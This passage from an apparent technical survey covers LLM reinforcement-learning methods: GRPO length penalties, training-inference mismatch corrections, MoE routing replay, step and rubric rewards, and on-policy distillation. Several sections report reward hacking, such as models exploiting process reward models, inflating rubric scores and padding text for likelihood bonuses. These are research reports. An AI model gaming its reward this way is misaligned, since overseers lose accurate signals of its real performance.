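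After brief SFT and then GRPO with this penalty, Qwen3-8B's responses on seven benchmarks shrank from about 8,300 tokens to 5,900 on average, while accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. For Qwen3-32B, length fell by 40% and accuracy by 2.6 points. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because the reward calculation uses the reference answer to determine when further checking is pointless, and the model has no reference answer when deployed.

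GRPO's rescaling can also magnify small length penalties. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and the penalties leave four with a reward of 0.99 and four with 0.97. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as in a group with four right answers and four wrong ones. A group that would otherwise have provided no training signal now pushes the model strongly toward shorter answers. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be only +0.01 and −0.01.

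### Two programs, two probabilities

The formulas so far assume that the training software has the probabilities with which the model generated its rollouts. In practice, an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, samples the rollouts quickly, and a separate training engine, such as Megatron or FSDP, computes the gradients. The two engines load the same weights but give the same token slightly different probabilities.

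The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The two engines add in different orders, and even a single engine can change its order when the number of requests it is handling changes.

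As a result, the rollouts are slightly off-policy even before the first update. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write the full ratio for a token as a product:

π_θ / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_θ / π_old)

Here μ is the inference engine's probability and π is the training engine's. The factor π_old / μ_old measures the mismatch between the engines. The factor π_θ / π_old measures staleness, or how far the policy has moved since it generated the rollouts.

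Both need to stay close to 1. The exact correction for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, which varies too much to use. Writing each ratio as 1 + δₜ, token-level methods such as GRPO in effect replace the product with a sum:

Πₜ (1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σₜ δₜ

The approximation works well only if the ratios stay close to 1. If all 5,000 tokens of a response had a ratio of 1.001, the product would be 148 and the approximation would give 6. Real deviations go in both directions and largely cancel, but small errors can still matter in long traces. The result also somewhat weakens the case for GSPO, which some of the same researchers made five months earlier, because it shows that token-level correction is sound when the ratios are close to 1.

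Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found a more natural way to measure the gap between engines. Let p be the training engine's probability for a sampled token, q the inference engine's, and k = p/q their ratio. The gap in log-odds is

ε = log( p / (1 − p) ) − log( q / (1 − q) )

where ε is now a displacement, unrelated to the clipping limit. It follows that (1 − p)e^ε = p(1 − q)/q = k − p, and therefore

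k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the training engine gives it 0.30, the odds differ by a factor of e^ε = 1.714. The ratio of the training probability to the inference probability is 0.30 + 0.70 × 1.714 = 1.5. For a token with a training probability of 0.99, the same factor gives a ratio of 0.99 + 0.01 × 1.714 = 1.007. The ratio therefore depends on both the difference between the engines and the token's probability.

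The displacement mostly removes the effect of confidence. The team grouped about 12 million tokens from Qwen1.5-MoE, a small open model, by confidence. The typical size of ε varied by a factor of 1.8 between groups, while that of log k varied by a factor of about 320,000.

### Truncating the correction

The obvious remedy is to multiply each token's gradient by k. This corrects the token probabilities exactly, but the engines occasionally disagree sharply, and a few tokens with enormous ratios can then dominate an update. Developers therefore accept some bias and limit the ratio:

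- Truncated importance sampling (TIS) lowers any ratio above a fixed cap, such as 2, to the cap.
- IcePop ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval.
- Calibrated importance sampling (CIS), proposed by Yu, Zhao and colleagues, caps e^ε at 1 + λ. This caps the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), so the limit is tighter for more confident tokens.

The team sets λ = 2.3, which makes the CIS cap 2.61 at p = 0.30 and 1.023 at p = 0.99. A token with p = 0.99 and q = 0.66 has a ratio of 1.5, the same as in the earlier example, and TIS leaves it unchanged. But the engines' odds for this token differ by a factor of 51, a sign of serious disagreement, and CIS cuts the ratio to 1.023.

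The team trained three models on GSM8K and averaged their scores on five math benchmarks.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
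| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS had the best average on all three models, but its lead over IcePop was less than a point each time. With three runs per method, that is close to the variation between runs. A test on Qwen1.5-MoE gives stronger evidence for calibrating the cap. With its fixed cap lowered to 1.13, TIS truncated about as many tokens as CIS did, but its average score fell to 8.9%. A low fixed cap acts mainly on uncertain tokens, where large ratios are normal.

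Setting a lower limit on the ratio also does harm. Raising the smallest weights cut the average from 34.8% to 6.0%. There was little noise to remove, because tokens with k below 1 contributed only 0.04% of the variance in k.

### Mixture-of-experts models

All three of those models are mixture-of-experts models, the type most affected by this problem. In such a model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last place, a rounding difference can change which one runs. The layer's output then changes abruptly, whereas in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, it would shift only slightly.

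In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same responses to 2,048 math problems through the training and inference engines. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, about 10% of the routers' choices differed between the engines, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as with Qwen3-8B, a dense model.

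Their remedy, called routing replay, records which experts the inference engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones. It halved the KL divergence between the engines, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense model's 0.00064. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that the engines differed more for Qwen1.5-MoE than for a dense model, even at tokens where every router chose the same experts in both engines. They suggested that different choices earlier in the text might be responsible. The replay result supports this explanation, though in a different model, because replay fixes the choices for the whole text and removed most of the gap with the dense model.

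Routing also changes when the weights are updated. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base used for the same response were different after a single update. GRPO needed a form of routing replay to train this model properly, but GSPO did not. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests without replay, GRPO collapsed after 120 steps, with a best average score of 48.8%, while GSPO reached 66.8% without collapsing.

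Zheng, Lin and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of processor hours to test such remedies on a model with 30 billion parameters. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with a correction for engine mismatch was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and replay to stay stable. Once training was stable, models that had started from different SFT data reached similar final scores. The studies in the earlier section on SFT found that the starting point mattered more, perhaps because their reinforcement learning was shorter or less stable.

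A drawback of replay is that an earlier policy or the other engine chooses the model's experts during training, but its own router chooses them once it is deployed. Zheng, Lin and colleagues point out that replay therefore optimises a slightly different policy from the one developers will deploy.

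## Rewards for individual steps and for answers no program can check

Suppose a rollout adding the primes below 20 keeps these running totals: 5, 10, 17, 27, 40, 57, 77. Two of its sums are wrong, since 17 + 11 is 28 and 57 + 19 is 76, but the errors cancel and the verifier accepts 77. If two of the eight rollouts in the group reach 77, GRPO gives every token of this one an advantage of +1.73, including the tokens of both wrong sums. Another rollout adds correctly as far as 58 and then writes 58 + 19 = 76. Its six correct sums get the same advantage as its mistake, −0.58.

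Comparing many rollouts reduces this problem only if bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that final-answer rewards also teach models to guess an answer and check it instead of giving up, because giving up earns no reward and a correct guess earns as much as a correct derivation. The paper does not test this conjecture with a controlled training run.

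### Scoring each step

A process reward model is a network that takes a problem and part of a trace and estimates the probability q that the latest step is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives log q as one possible reward for the step. A step with q = 0.9 earns −0.11, and a step with q = 0.1 earns −2.30.

Training such a network requires labelled steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels that mark steps in model-written solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. The team used the resulting reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train a policy.

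*Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced the human labels with estimates. A model completes the solution several times from each step, and a program counts how many completions reach the known answer. In the primes example, seven of eight completions might succeed after the correct total of 28, and one of eight after the wrong total of 27, giving scores of 0.875 and 0.125. A cruder version accepts any step from which at least one completion succeeds, so it would accept the wrong total too. Both versions measure the model's success from a given step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct, so a valid step towards a proof that the model cannot finish scores zero.

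The simplest way to use step scores in training is to reduce them to one number per rollout, such as the lowest score, but then all the tokens still share one advantage. CAPO, a method described in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), has a language model find the incorrect steps and penalises only the tokens inside them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, add a local advantage to the usual one:

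Aᵢₜ = Aᵢ + λ Σᵣ Mᵢₜᵣ Aᵢᵣ

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i for its final answer and format, Aᵢᵣ is the advantage of part r of its trace, and Mᵢₜᵣ is 1 if token t is in that part and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, if Aᵢ is +1.73 and Aᵢᵣ is −1.00, the tokens in part r get a combined advantage of +0.73.

In VeriLogic, the model decides from given facts whether a statement is true, false or undecided. It argues for each possibility in turn, and the proof checker Lean checks its proofs that the statement is true and that it is false. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six benchmarks, without the proof repairs that the full system makes when in use.

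| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Random rewards | 91.9% |
| Answer and format reward only | 92.7% |
| Local advantages on the right part | 93.7% |
| Local advantages on the whole response | 90.8% |
| Local advantages on random stretches of text | 86.9% |
| Local advantages for "true" and "false" swapped | 72.8% |

Step rewards hurt performance badly when misplaced and raised accuracy by one point, or about 16 of the 1,700 test questions, when placed correctly. Random rewards produced most of the improvement from ordinary GRPO. This is weak evidence that local advantages raise accuracy, at least for a model that starts at 90%.

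### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in free-form reasoning, and harder to tell whether a step is correct, since human labeling does not scale and labels from a model were not good enough. DeepSeek also expected the policy to learn to exploit any learned reward model, and retraining that model would have taken more computation and complicated the training. DeepSeek still thought such models were useful for ranking finished responses.

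The worry about exploitation was justified. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using only the scores of process reward models. On AIME problems, the scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Low accuracy is unsurprising for such a small model on these problems, but its mostly wrong answers should not have received near-perfect scores.

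### Steps that a program can check

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (May 2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues avoided the learned reward model by making the steps checkable. They first used SFT on 10,000 chess positions to teach a fixed format. Each trace considers three candidate moves and states what each one captures, whether it gives check, how play might continue and the resulting chance of winning. A program can find these claims by their position in the text and check them against the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

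Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles then used the reward

R = R_format + R_answer + λ Σₖ wₖ rₖ

where rₖ is the score for claims of type k and the weights wₖ sum to 1. A numerical claim gets full credit within a tolerance and less as the error grows. The weights favour whatever the model is still bad at. If μₖ is the recent average score for type k, then wₖ is proportional to exp((1 − μₖ)/T), with a minimum so that no type drops out. With T = 0.5 and two types of claim averaging 0.9 and 0.4, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73.

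| Model | Training | Finds the best move | Average error in stated win rates | Move agrees with the trace's own win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SFT only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| | SFT, then answer reward | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| | SFT, then answer and claim rewards | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| | SFT, then answer reward | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
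| | SFT, then answer and claim rewards | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

When trained with only the answer reward, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions but still found the best move more than half the time. It is very unlikely to have chosen moves by the win rates it wrote down. The claim rewards made the traces much more accurate and consistent but barely changed the moves. The written win rates were still off by 22 to 29 percentage points on average.

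The pattern was similar with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K. The answer reward raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of final answers that matched the trace's conclusion fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The share of sums in the traces that were correct rose slightly in Kim and colleagues' results, from 63.8% to 65.8%, although they write that the answer reward damages arithmetic too. Adding claim rewards raised the share of correct sums to 90.5% and the share of matching answers to 88.9%, with accuracy at 76.3%.

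A fixed format limits what a model can gain by cheating, but only for the claims on the list. When rewarded only for its answers, the Qwen model began to repeat candidate moves, and the average number of different ones fell from 2.20 to 1.65. The method also needs a program like Stockfish, which most domains lack.

### Accuracy without better steps

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul got a large gain in accuracy from step rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, whose reference solutions include the intermediate calculations. The step reward was the share of the model's steps whose result matched the reference, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They mixed it with the usual answer reward in different proportions.

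| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy | Valid traces, on 45 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | – |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% |

The model trained only on step rewards had the best accuracy but the fewest valid traces, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that such rewards produce more valid steps. The model wrote too many steps, repeated some and contradicted itself, which makes sense because the reward counts matching numbers but doesn't check how they fit together.

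Step rewards may have helped accuracy because a weak model often fails all five attempts at a problem. An answer reward then scores all five the same, so the model learns nothing from them, while a step reward can still score a nearly correct attempt above a hopeless one. That advantage should shrink as the model improves, and Kim and colleagues' slightly larger and newer model gained only 0.3 points. Each result in the table also comes from a single training run, so the ten-point gap needs to be confirmed with more runs.

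A reward can raise accuracy even when it doesn't measure whether the steps are true. In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) trained a classifier to label each sentence of a trace by its role in an argument, such as claim, evidence or expression of doubt. The reward is higher for orderly sequences, such as evidence followed by a claim. Adding it to rewards for accuracy and length raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.7% on GSM8K. But as Kim and Yang acknowledge, a fluent argument from a false premise also scores well, so this reward has to be combined with the one for correct answers.

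### Rubrics and judges

No program can decide whether an essay or a piece of medical advice is good, so developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt, and have a language model judge whether the response meets each one. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes. Suppose a question about a headache has criteria for naming the likely cause (weight 3), saying when to see a doctor (weight 2) and using plain language (weight 1). A response that meets only the first and last earns 4/6, or 0.67.

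The judge may wrongly decide that a response meets a criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the things that sway judges. A better judge reduces these errors, but doesn't help when the rubric omits a criterion. The headache rubric has no criterion against false statements, so a response can add three invented causes without losing points.

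*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separated these two problems with a panel of three strong judges from different model families. The judges rated the trained model above the original when they used the rubric, but below it when they judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had made responses more complete and more likely to include content listed in the rubric, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This bias is probably common, because it is easier to write a criterion for something a response should include than for everything it should avoid.

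### How likely the trace makes a reference answer

Many questions come with a good answer but no program that could recognise other good answers. One solution is to measure how much a trace helps the model predict the answer it was given. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, sample a trace z for question x and compute the probability of each token of the reference answer y*:

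cᵢ = π(y*ᵢ | x, z, y*₁, …, y*ᵢ₋₁)

The reward is some combination of these probabilities, minus the same combination computed with an empty trace. If the trace did not help, the reward is zero. GRPO then compares the rewards within a group as usual. The update also trains the model directly on the answer tokens, much as SFT does.

How the token probabilities are combined matters a great deal. For example, a reference answer might have 50 tokens, of which one is the number 77 and 49 are ordinary wording. Without a reasoning trace, the model gives 77 a probability of 0.05 and each other token 0.90. A trace that contains the calculation raises the probability of 77 to 0.90. Another trace contains no mathematics but sets up the phrasing, which raises the probability of each of the other 49 tokens to 0.95.

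| Combination | Reward for working out the sum | Reward for setting up the phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.017 | 0.049 |
| Product | 0.0049 | 0.0038 |
| Geometric mean | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| Sum weighted by −log of the probability without a trace | 2.55 | 0.26 |

The arithmetic mean gives the useless trace almost three times as much reward. An earlier method, RLPR, uses this mean, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments its traces soon became short and repetitive. The product is the probability of the whole answer, so it equals the average reward for sampling an answer and requiring an exact match. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from the product if that probability starts near zero, as it does for most long answers. The weighted sum concentrates the reward on tokens that the model could not predict without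 reasoning.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 200,000 questions and answers without traces. On GSM8K, SFT on the answers scored 29.0%, RLPR 65.0% and the weighted sum 76.0%. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, the same three methods scored 30.3%, 29.3% and 31.0%. The largest gains came on mathematics, where a program could have checked the answers. The case for using the method on essays or advice still rests mostly on analogy.

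These rewards can be accurate. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test on general questions in which RLPR's score ranked a good response above a bad one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model used as a verifier and 61% for a rule-based verifier. But the rewards are too low for correct answers worded differently from the reference, so a model may learn the reference's phrasing along with its content.

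The reference answer also has to stay fixed. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for the likelihood of the model's own response, and the model learned to write predictable text. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

### Reasoning about the next token

In any text, the next token can serve as the reference answer at each position. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this for what they call reinforcement pre-training. The model reads the start of a text, writes a reasoning trace and predicts how the text continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. Because most tokens are easy to predict, a small model is first used to select the positions where its own predictions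 are uncertain.

The experiment was narrower than the method's name suggests. Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, and trained it further on the text of 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. At the easiest of the selected positions, the model predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly without a reasoning trace. With a trace, it predicted 3.3% correctly before the further training and 45.1% afterwards, so most of the improvement only brought it level with direct prediction.

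After a further round of ordinary reinforcement learning, this model scored 58.3% on a set of reasoning problems, compared with 52.7% for the same model without reinforcement pre-training. Ordinary next-token training on the same text gave 13.0%, but that is a poor baseline because training only on short solutions removes the model's tendency to write long traces.

In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (August 2026), Tang, Fang and colleagues supplied the missing baseline. They tried several ways of adding 421,000 short human solutions to SFT on 152,000 long traces. They then trained all the models, which were based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with the same reinforcement learning on checked answers. The scores are averages over six sets of competition problems.

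| Use of the short solutions | Before reinforcement learning on answers | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| SFT on the solutions, then on the traces | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Rewards for predicting the next token | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| Rewards for predicting the next sentence | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| SFT on solutions and traces mixed together | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Mixed SFT performed best, with less than a sixtieth of the computation that either kind of prediction reward needed. It scored low before reinforcement learning because two response formats conflicted, a problem that the reinforcement learning fixed.

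A model can match real text exactly without reasoning, even though such a match is hard to fake. Tang and colleagues found that the model could predict nearly half of the supposedly difficult tokens without a reasoning trace. During training, its traces shrank to a few templates that completed the nearby phrase. Preventing this collapse did not help. Adding prediction rewards after mixed SFT did not help either, and the 2024 AIME score was 86.4% with them, compared with 87.5% without. The short solutions were useful training data, but the model could learn from them without reasoning about each token.

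## Distillation in which a teacher scores the student's own reasoning

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trace and the answer, and a stronger teacher model scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. This requires no verifier, rubric or reference answer. The student trains on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, which avoids the exposure bias of SFT, but it still learns from a better model, as in SFT on a teacher's traces. Researchers described the method in 2023. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* helped to popularise it by repeating the Qwen3 team's finding that it matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute.

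### A reward for every token

One training step goes as follows:

1. The student samples a response to a problem.
2. The teacher processes the finished response in a single pass and gives a probability for each token, given the text before it. The teacher writes nothing.
3. Each token gets the reward rₜ = log π_T(yₜ) − log π_S(yₜ), where π_T is the teacher's probability and π_S the student's.
4. The training algorithm uses each reward as that token's advantage, which moves the student toward the teacher.

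If the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.1, and the teacher gives that token 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61. If the student gave the token 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is ln(0.01/0.4) = −3.69. When the student adds 17 and 11 and writes 27, a good teacher gives that token a very low probability, so the penalty falls on the mistake. GRPO would instead give every token in the rollout the same advantage.

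Averaged over the tokens that the student might write at one position, the reward equals minus the reverse KL divergence:

D(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σᵥ π_S(v) log( π_S(v) / π_T(v) )

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the average reward never exceeds zero, and the student gains nothing by being better than its teacher.

The exact size of the rewards seems to matter little. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced each reward with +1 or −1 according to its sign. A Qwen3-4B student that started at 42.0 on six math benchmarks reached 65.1 this way and 64.1 with the usual rewards. It reached 64.5 when they rewarded only the tokens that the teacher considered more than about twice as likely as the student did, which were under 1.5% of all tokens. The teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning, so the two already agreed on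 almost every token.

### Forward and reverse KL

SFT on a teacher's traces minimises the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two models:

D(π_T ‖ π_S) = Σᵥ π_T(v) log( π_T(v) / π_S(v) )

Each token of a teacher's trace is a sample from π_T, so on average the SFT loss −log π_S differs from the forward KL only by the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change. Suppose a problem has two equally good methods, and a third continuation is nonsense. Forward KL heavily penalises a student that gives almost no probability to one of the good methods, whereas reverse KL heavily penalises a student that gives substantial probability to the nonsense.

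| | Method A | Method B | Nonsense | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student that commits to A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Student that spreads its probability | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The student that uses only one method and rarely writes nonsense has the lower reverse KL, while the student that covers both methods has the lower forward KL, even though it writes nonsense 30% of the time.

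Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that the direction of the KL and the source of the text are separate choices. With the teacher's full distribution at hand, a developer can compute either divergence on either model's text. They also compare the gradients with respect to the score that the student's network gives token v:

- Forward: π_S(v) − π_T(v)
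- Reverse: π_S(v) [ log( π_S(v) / π_T(v) ) − D ], where D is the reverse KL at that position

If the teacher gives a token probability 0.5, the student gives it 0.001 and D is 1, the forward KL gradient has size 0.499 and the reverse KL gradient 0.007. Training with reverse KL can therefore do little to raise the probability of tokens the student almost never writes. It can also produce enormous updates, because the logarithm of the probability ratio grows without bound as the teacher's probability approaches zero.

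### A teacher that has the solution

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, usually the worked solution y*:

π_T(v | h) = π_S(v | h, y*)

where h is the problem and the response so far. The student writes without the solution, and the copy with the solution scores the text. A later section covers what a model learns from a prompt that only its teacher saw.

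Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, object that a teacher's preferred step may not help the student. The teacher might start a proof that the student cannot finish, or give a low score to a valid method that differs from its own. They weight each teacher token by its advantage for the student, which is the student's success rate after that token minus the student's success rate without it. If a student would succeed 40% of the time from some point but only 25% of the time after the teacher's token, the weight is −0.15.

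The method estimates these weights from ordinary rollouts, but it again needs a verifier. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a separate 4-billion-parameter teacher, it beat the baselines by 2.4 points on the 2024 AIME, which is less than one problem, and by 3.3 points on AMC problems. Plain distillation improved quickly and then levelled off.

### Merging specialists into one model

Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once can improve one skill at the expense of another. In 2026, several developers instead trained a specialist for each field and merged the specialists by on-policy distillation, using the specialist in each prompt's field as the teacher. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, add that this approach also lets separate teams build specialists in parallel. They credit Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing it.

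The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages. Xiaomi first applied SFT, then trained specialists by reinforcement learning in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety, and finally distilled them into one student. The last stage adds the verifier's advantage to the teacher's score:

Aₜ = log( π_T(yₜ) / π_S(yₜ) ) + α A_outcome

The second term can reward the student for correct answers that the teacher considers unlikely. The student's score rose from 89.3% to 94.1% on the 2025 AIME, where its teacher scored 93.9%, and from 67.8% to 73.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, where its teacher scored 74.2%. But its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, and on BrowseComp, a test of web research, it closed only a third of the gap to a teacher trained by SFT.

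*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialist models, each trained by SFT and then GRPO. DeepSeek computes the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary at every position because it found that scoring only the sampled token gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable.

NVIDIA found the reverse in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Matching the teacher's full distribution, or its most likely tokens, never beat scoring the sampled token and did worse on some agentic tasks. NVIDIA suspects that the full distribution is unreliable after text the teacher would not have written. *MOPD* (2026), a follow-up on Xiaomi's method, found little difference between the two kinds of score when the teachers came from the same model as the student.

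Nemotron 3 Ultra went through SFT, reinforcement learning on all tasks, and two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers. For the second round, NVIDIA trained some new teachers starting from the first round's student.

| Benchmark | Student before distillation | After two rounds | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
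| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The reasoning teacher had been trained on many DeepSeek-V4-Pro traces that the student was not trained on. NVIDIA attributes the result in the last row to the teacher scoring only what the student generates, which means it cannot pass on a line of reasoning that the student rarely begins. This explanation is consistent with the reverse-KL gradient being weak for tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

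For some teachers, the student first went through a light round of SFT on the teacher's data. Without this warm-up, the student scored only 35.3 on GDPVal, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam barely changed. The comparison doesn't include a score for the student after the warm-up alone, so part of the GDPVal gain may come from SFT rather than distillation.

Later developers varied the method. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists by reverse KL alone, while *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses forward KL on each teacher's 32 most likely tokens. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), MiMo-V2.5 includes a frozen copy of the student among its teachers, which limits drift on prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs.

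Other 2026 models do without this kind of merging. Lambert and Timbers list three:

- Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combines three specialists by SFT on their traces, followed by more reinforcement learning.
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 goes from SFT to joint reinforcement learning on text and images.
- Zhipu's GLM-5 goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use in turn, with some distillation across the stages.

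NVIDIA itself used multi-teacher distillation for only one of its two October models, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

### Whether the student's own text is worth the cost

On-policy distillation needs new responses from the student throughout training, whereas a file of teacher traces can be reused for many runs. Two studies from September 2026 tested the benefits of generating these extra responses.

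In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared the same student in different ways and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The text student was Qwen3-8B, taught by Qwen3-32B, and the image student was the matching vision-language model. Scores are averages over eight text benchmarks and twenty with images.

| Preparation | Text, before RL | Text, after RL | Images, before RL | Images, after RL |
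|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| SFT on teacher responses | 37.8 | 47.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 63.0 |

In text, distillation added half a point before reinforcement learning and seven points after it. Pass@64 did not predict the larger gain, since it was 80.0% with distillation and 80.4% without. The team tentatively suggests that distillation brings the student closer to the teacher without ruling out alternatives. At words typical of reasoning, the student's uncertainty (entropy) was 1.05 after distillation, 0.97 with no preparation and 0.24 after SFT.

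The 11.7-point lead over SFT probably overstates the usual advantage. This SFT run left the text model worse than it was with no preparation, whereas Limozin and colleagues got strong results from SFT followed by reinforcement learning in the work on software bugs described earlier. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed for preparation.

In another test with images, Dong and colleagues varied the direction of the KL and whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. With student text, reverse KL scored higher than forward KL before reinforcement learning (60.7 against 60.2), but lower afterwards (63.0 against 64.9). Teacher text scored worse at both stages, with 61.9 for reverse KL and 59.2 for forward KL after reinforcement learning.

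Piskorz and colleagues found much less benefit from training on student text. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, and changed one factor at a time. The best average accuracy was 72% after training on student text and 73% after training on teacher text. Accuracy with forward KL was between 71% and 73% in every setting. With reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%, and reverse KL usually worked well only with student text.

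Their results also count against the idea that training on a model's own text protects its other skills. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model had written the text. Student text did lead by 10 to 15 points on a harder version of the arithmetic task, but this lead did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning, and the best final models had started from teacher text.

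Response length may explain much of the disagreement. In the main experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, teacher responses averaged 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for a student to stray. Dong and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens. When Piskorz and colleagues tried mathematics with responses of about 622 tokens, student text with reverse KL performed best, though they ran each condition only once. Kang and colleagues found that the best SFT model before reinforcement learning is often not the best one after it, and both studies extend this finding to distillation.

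### Where the teacher's scores fail

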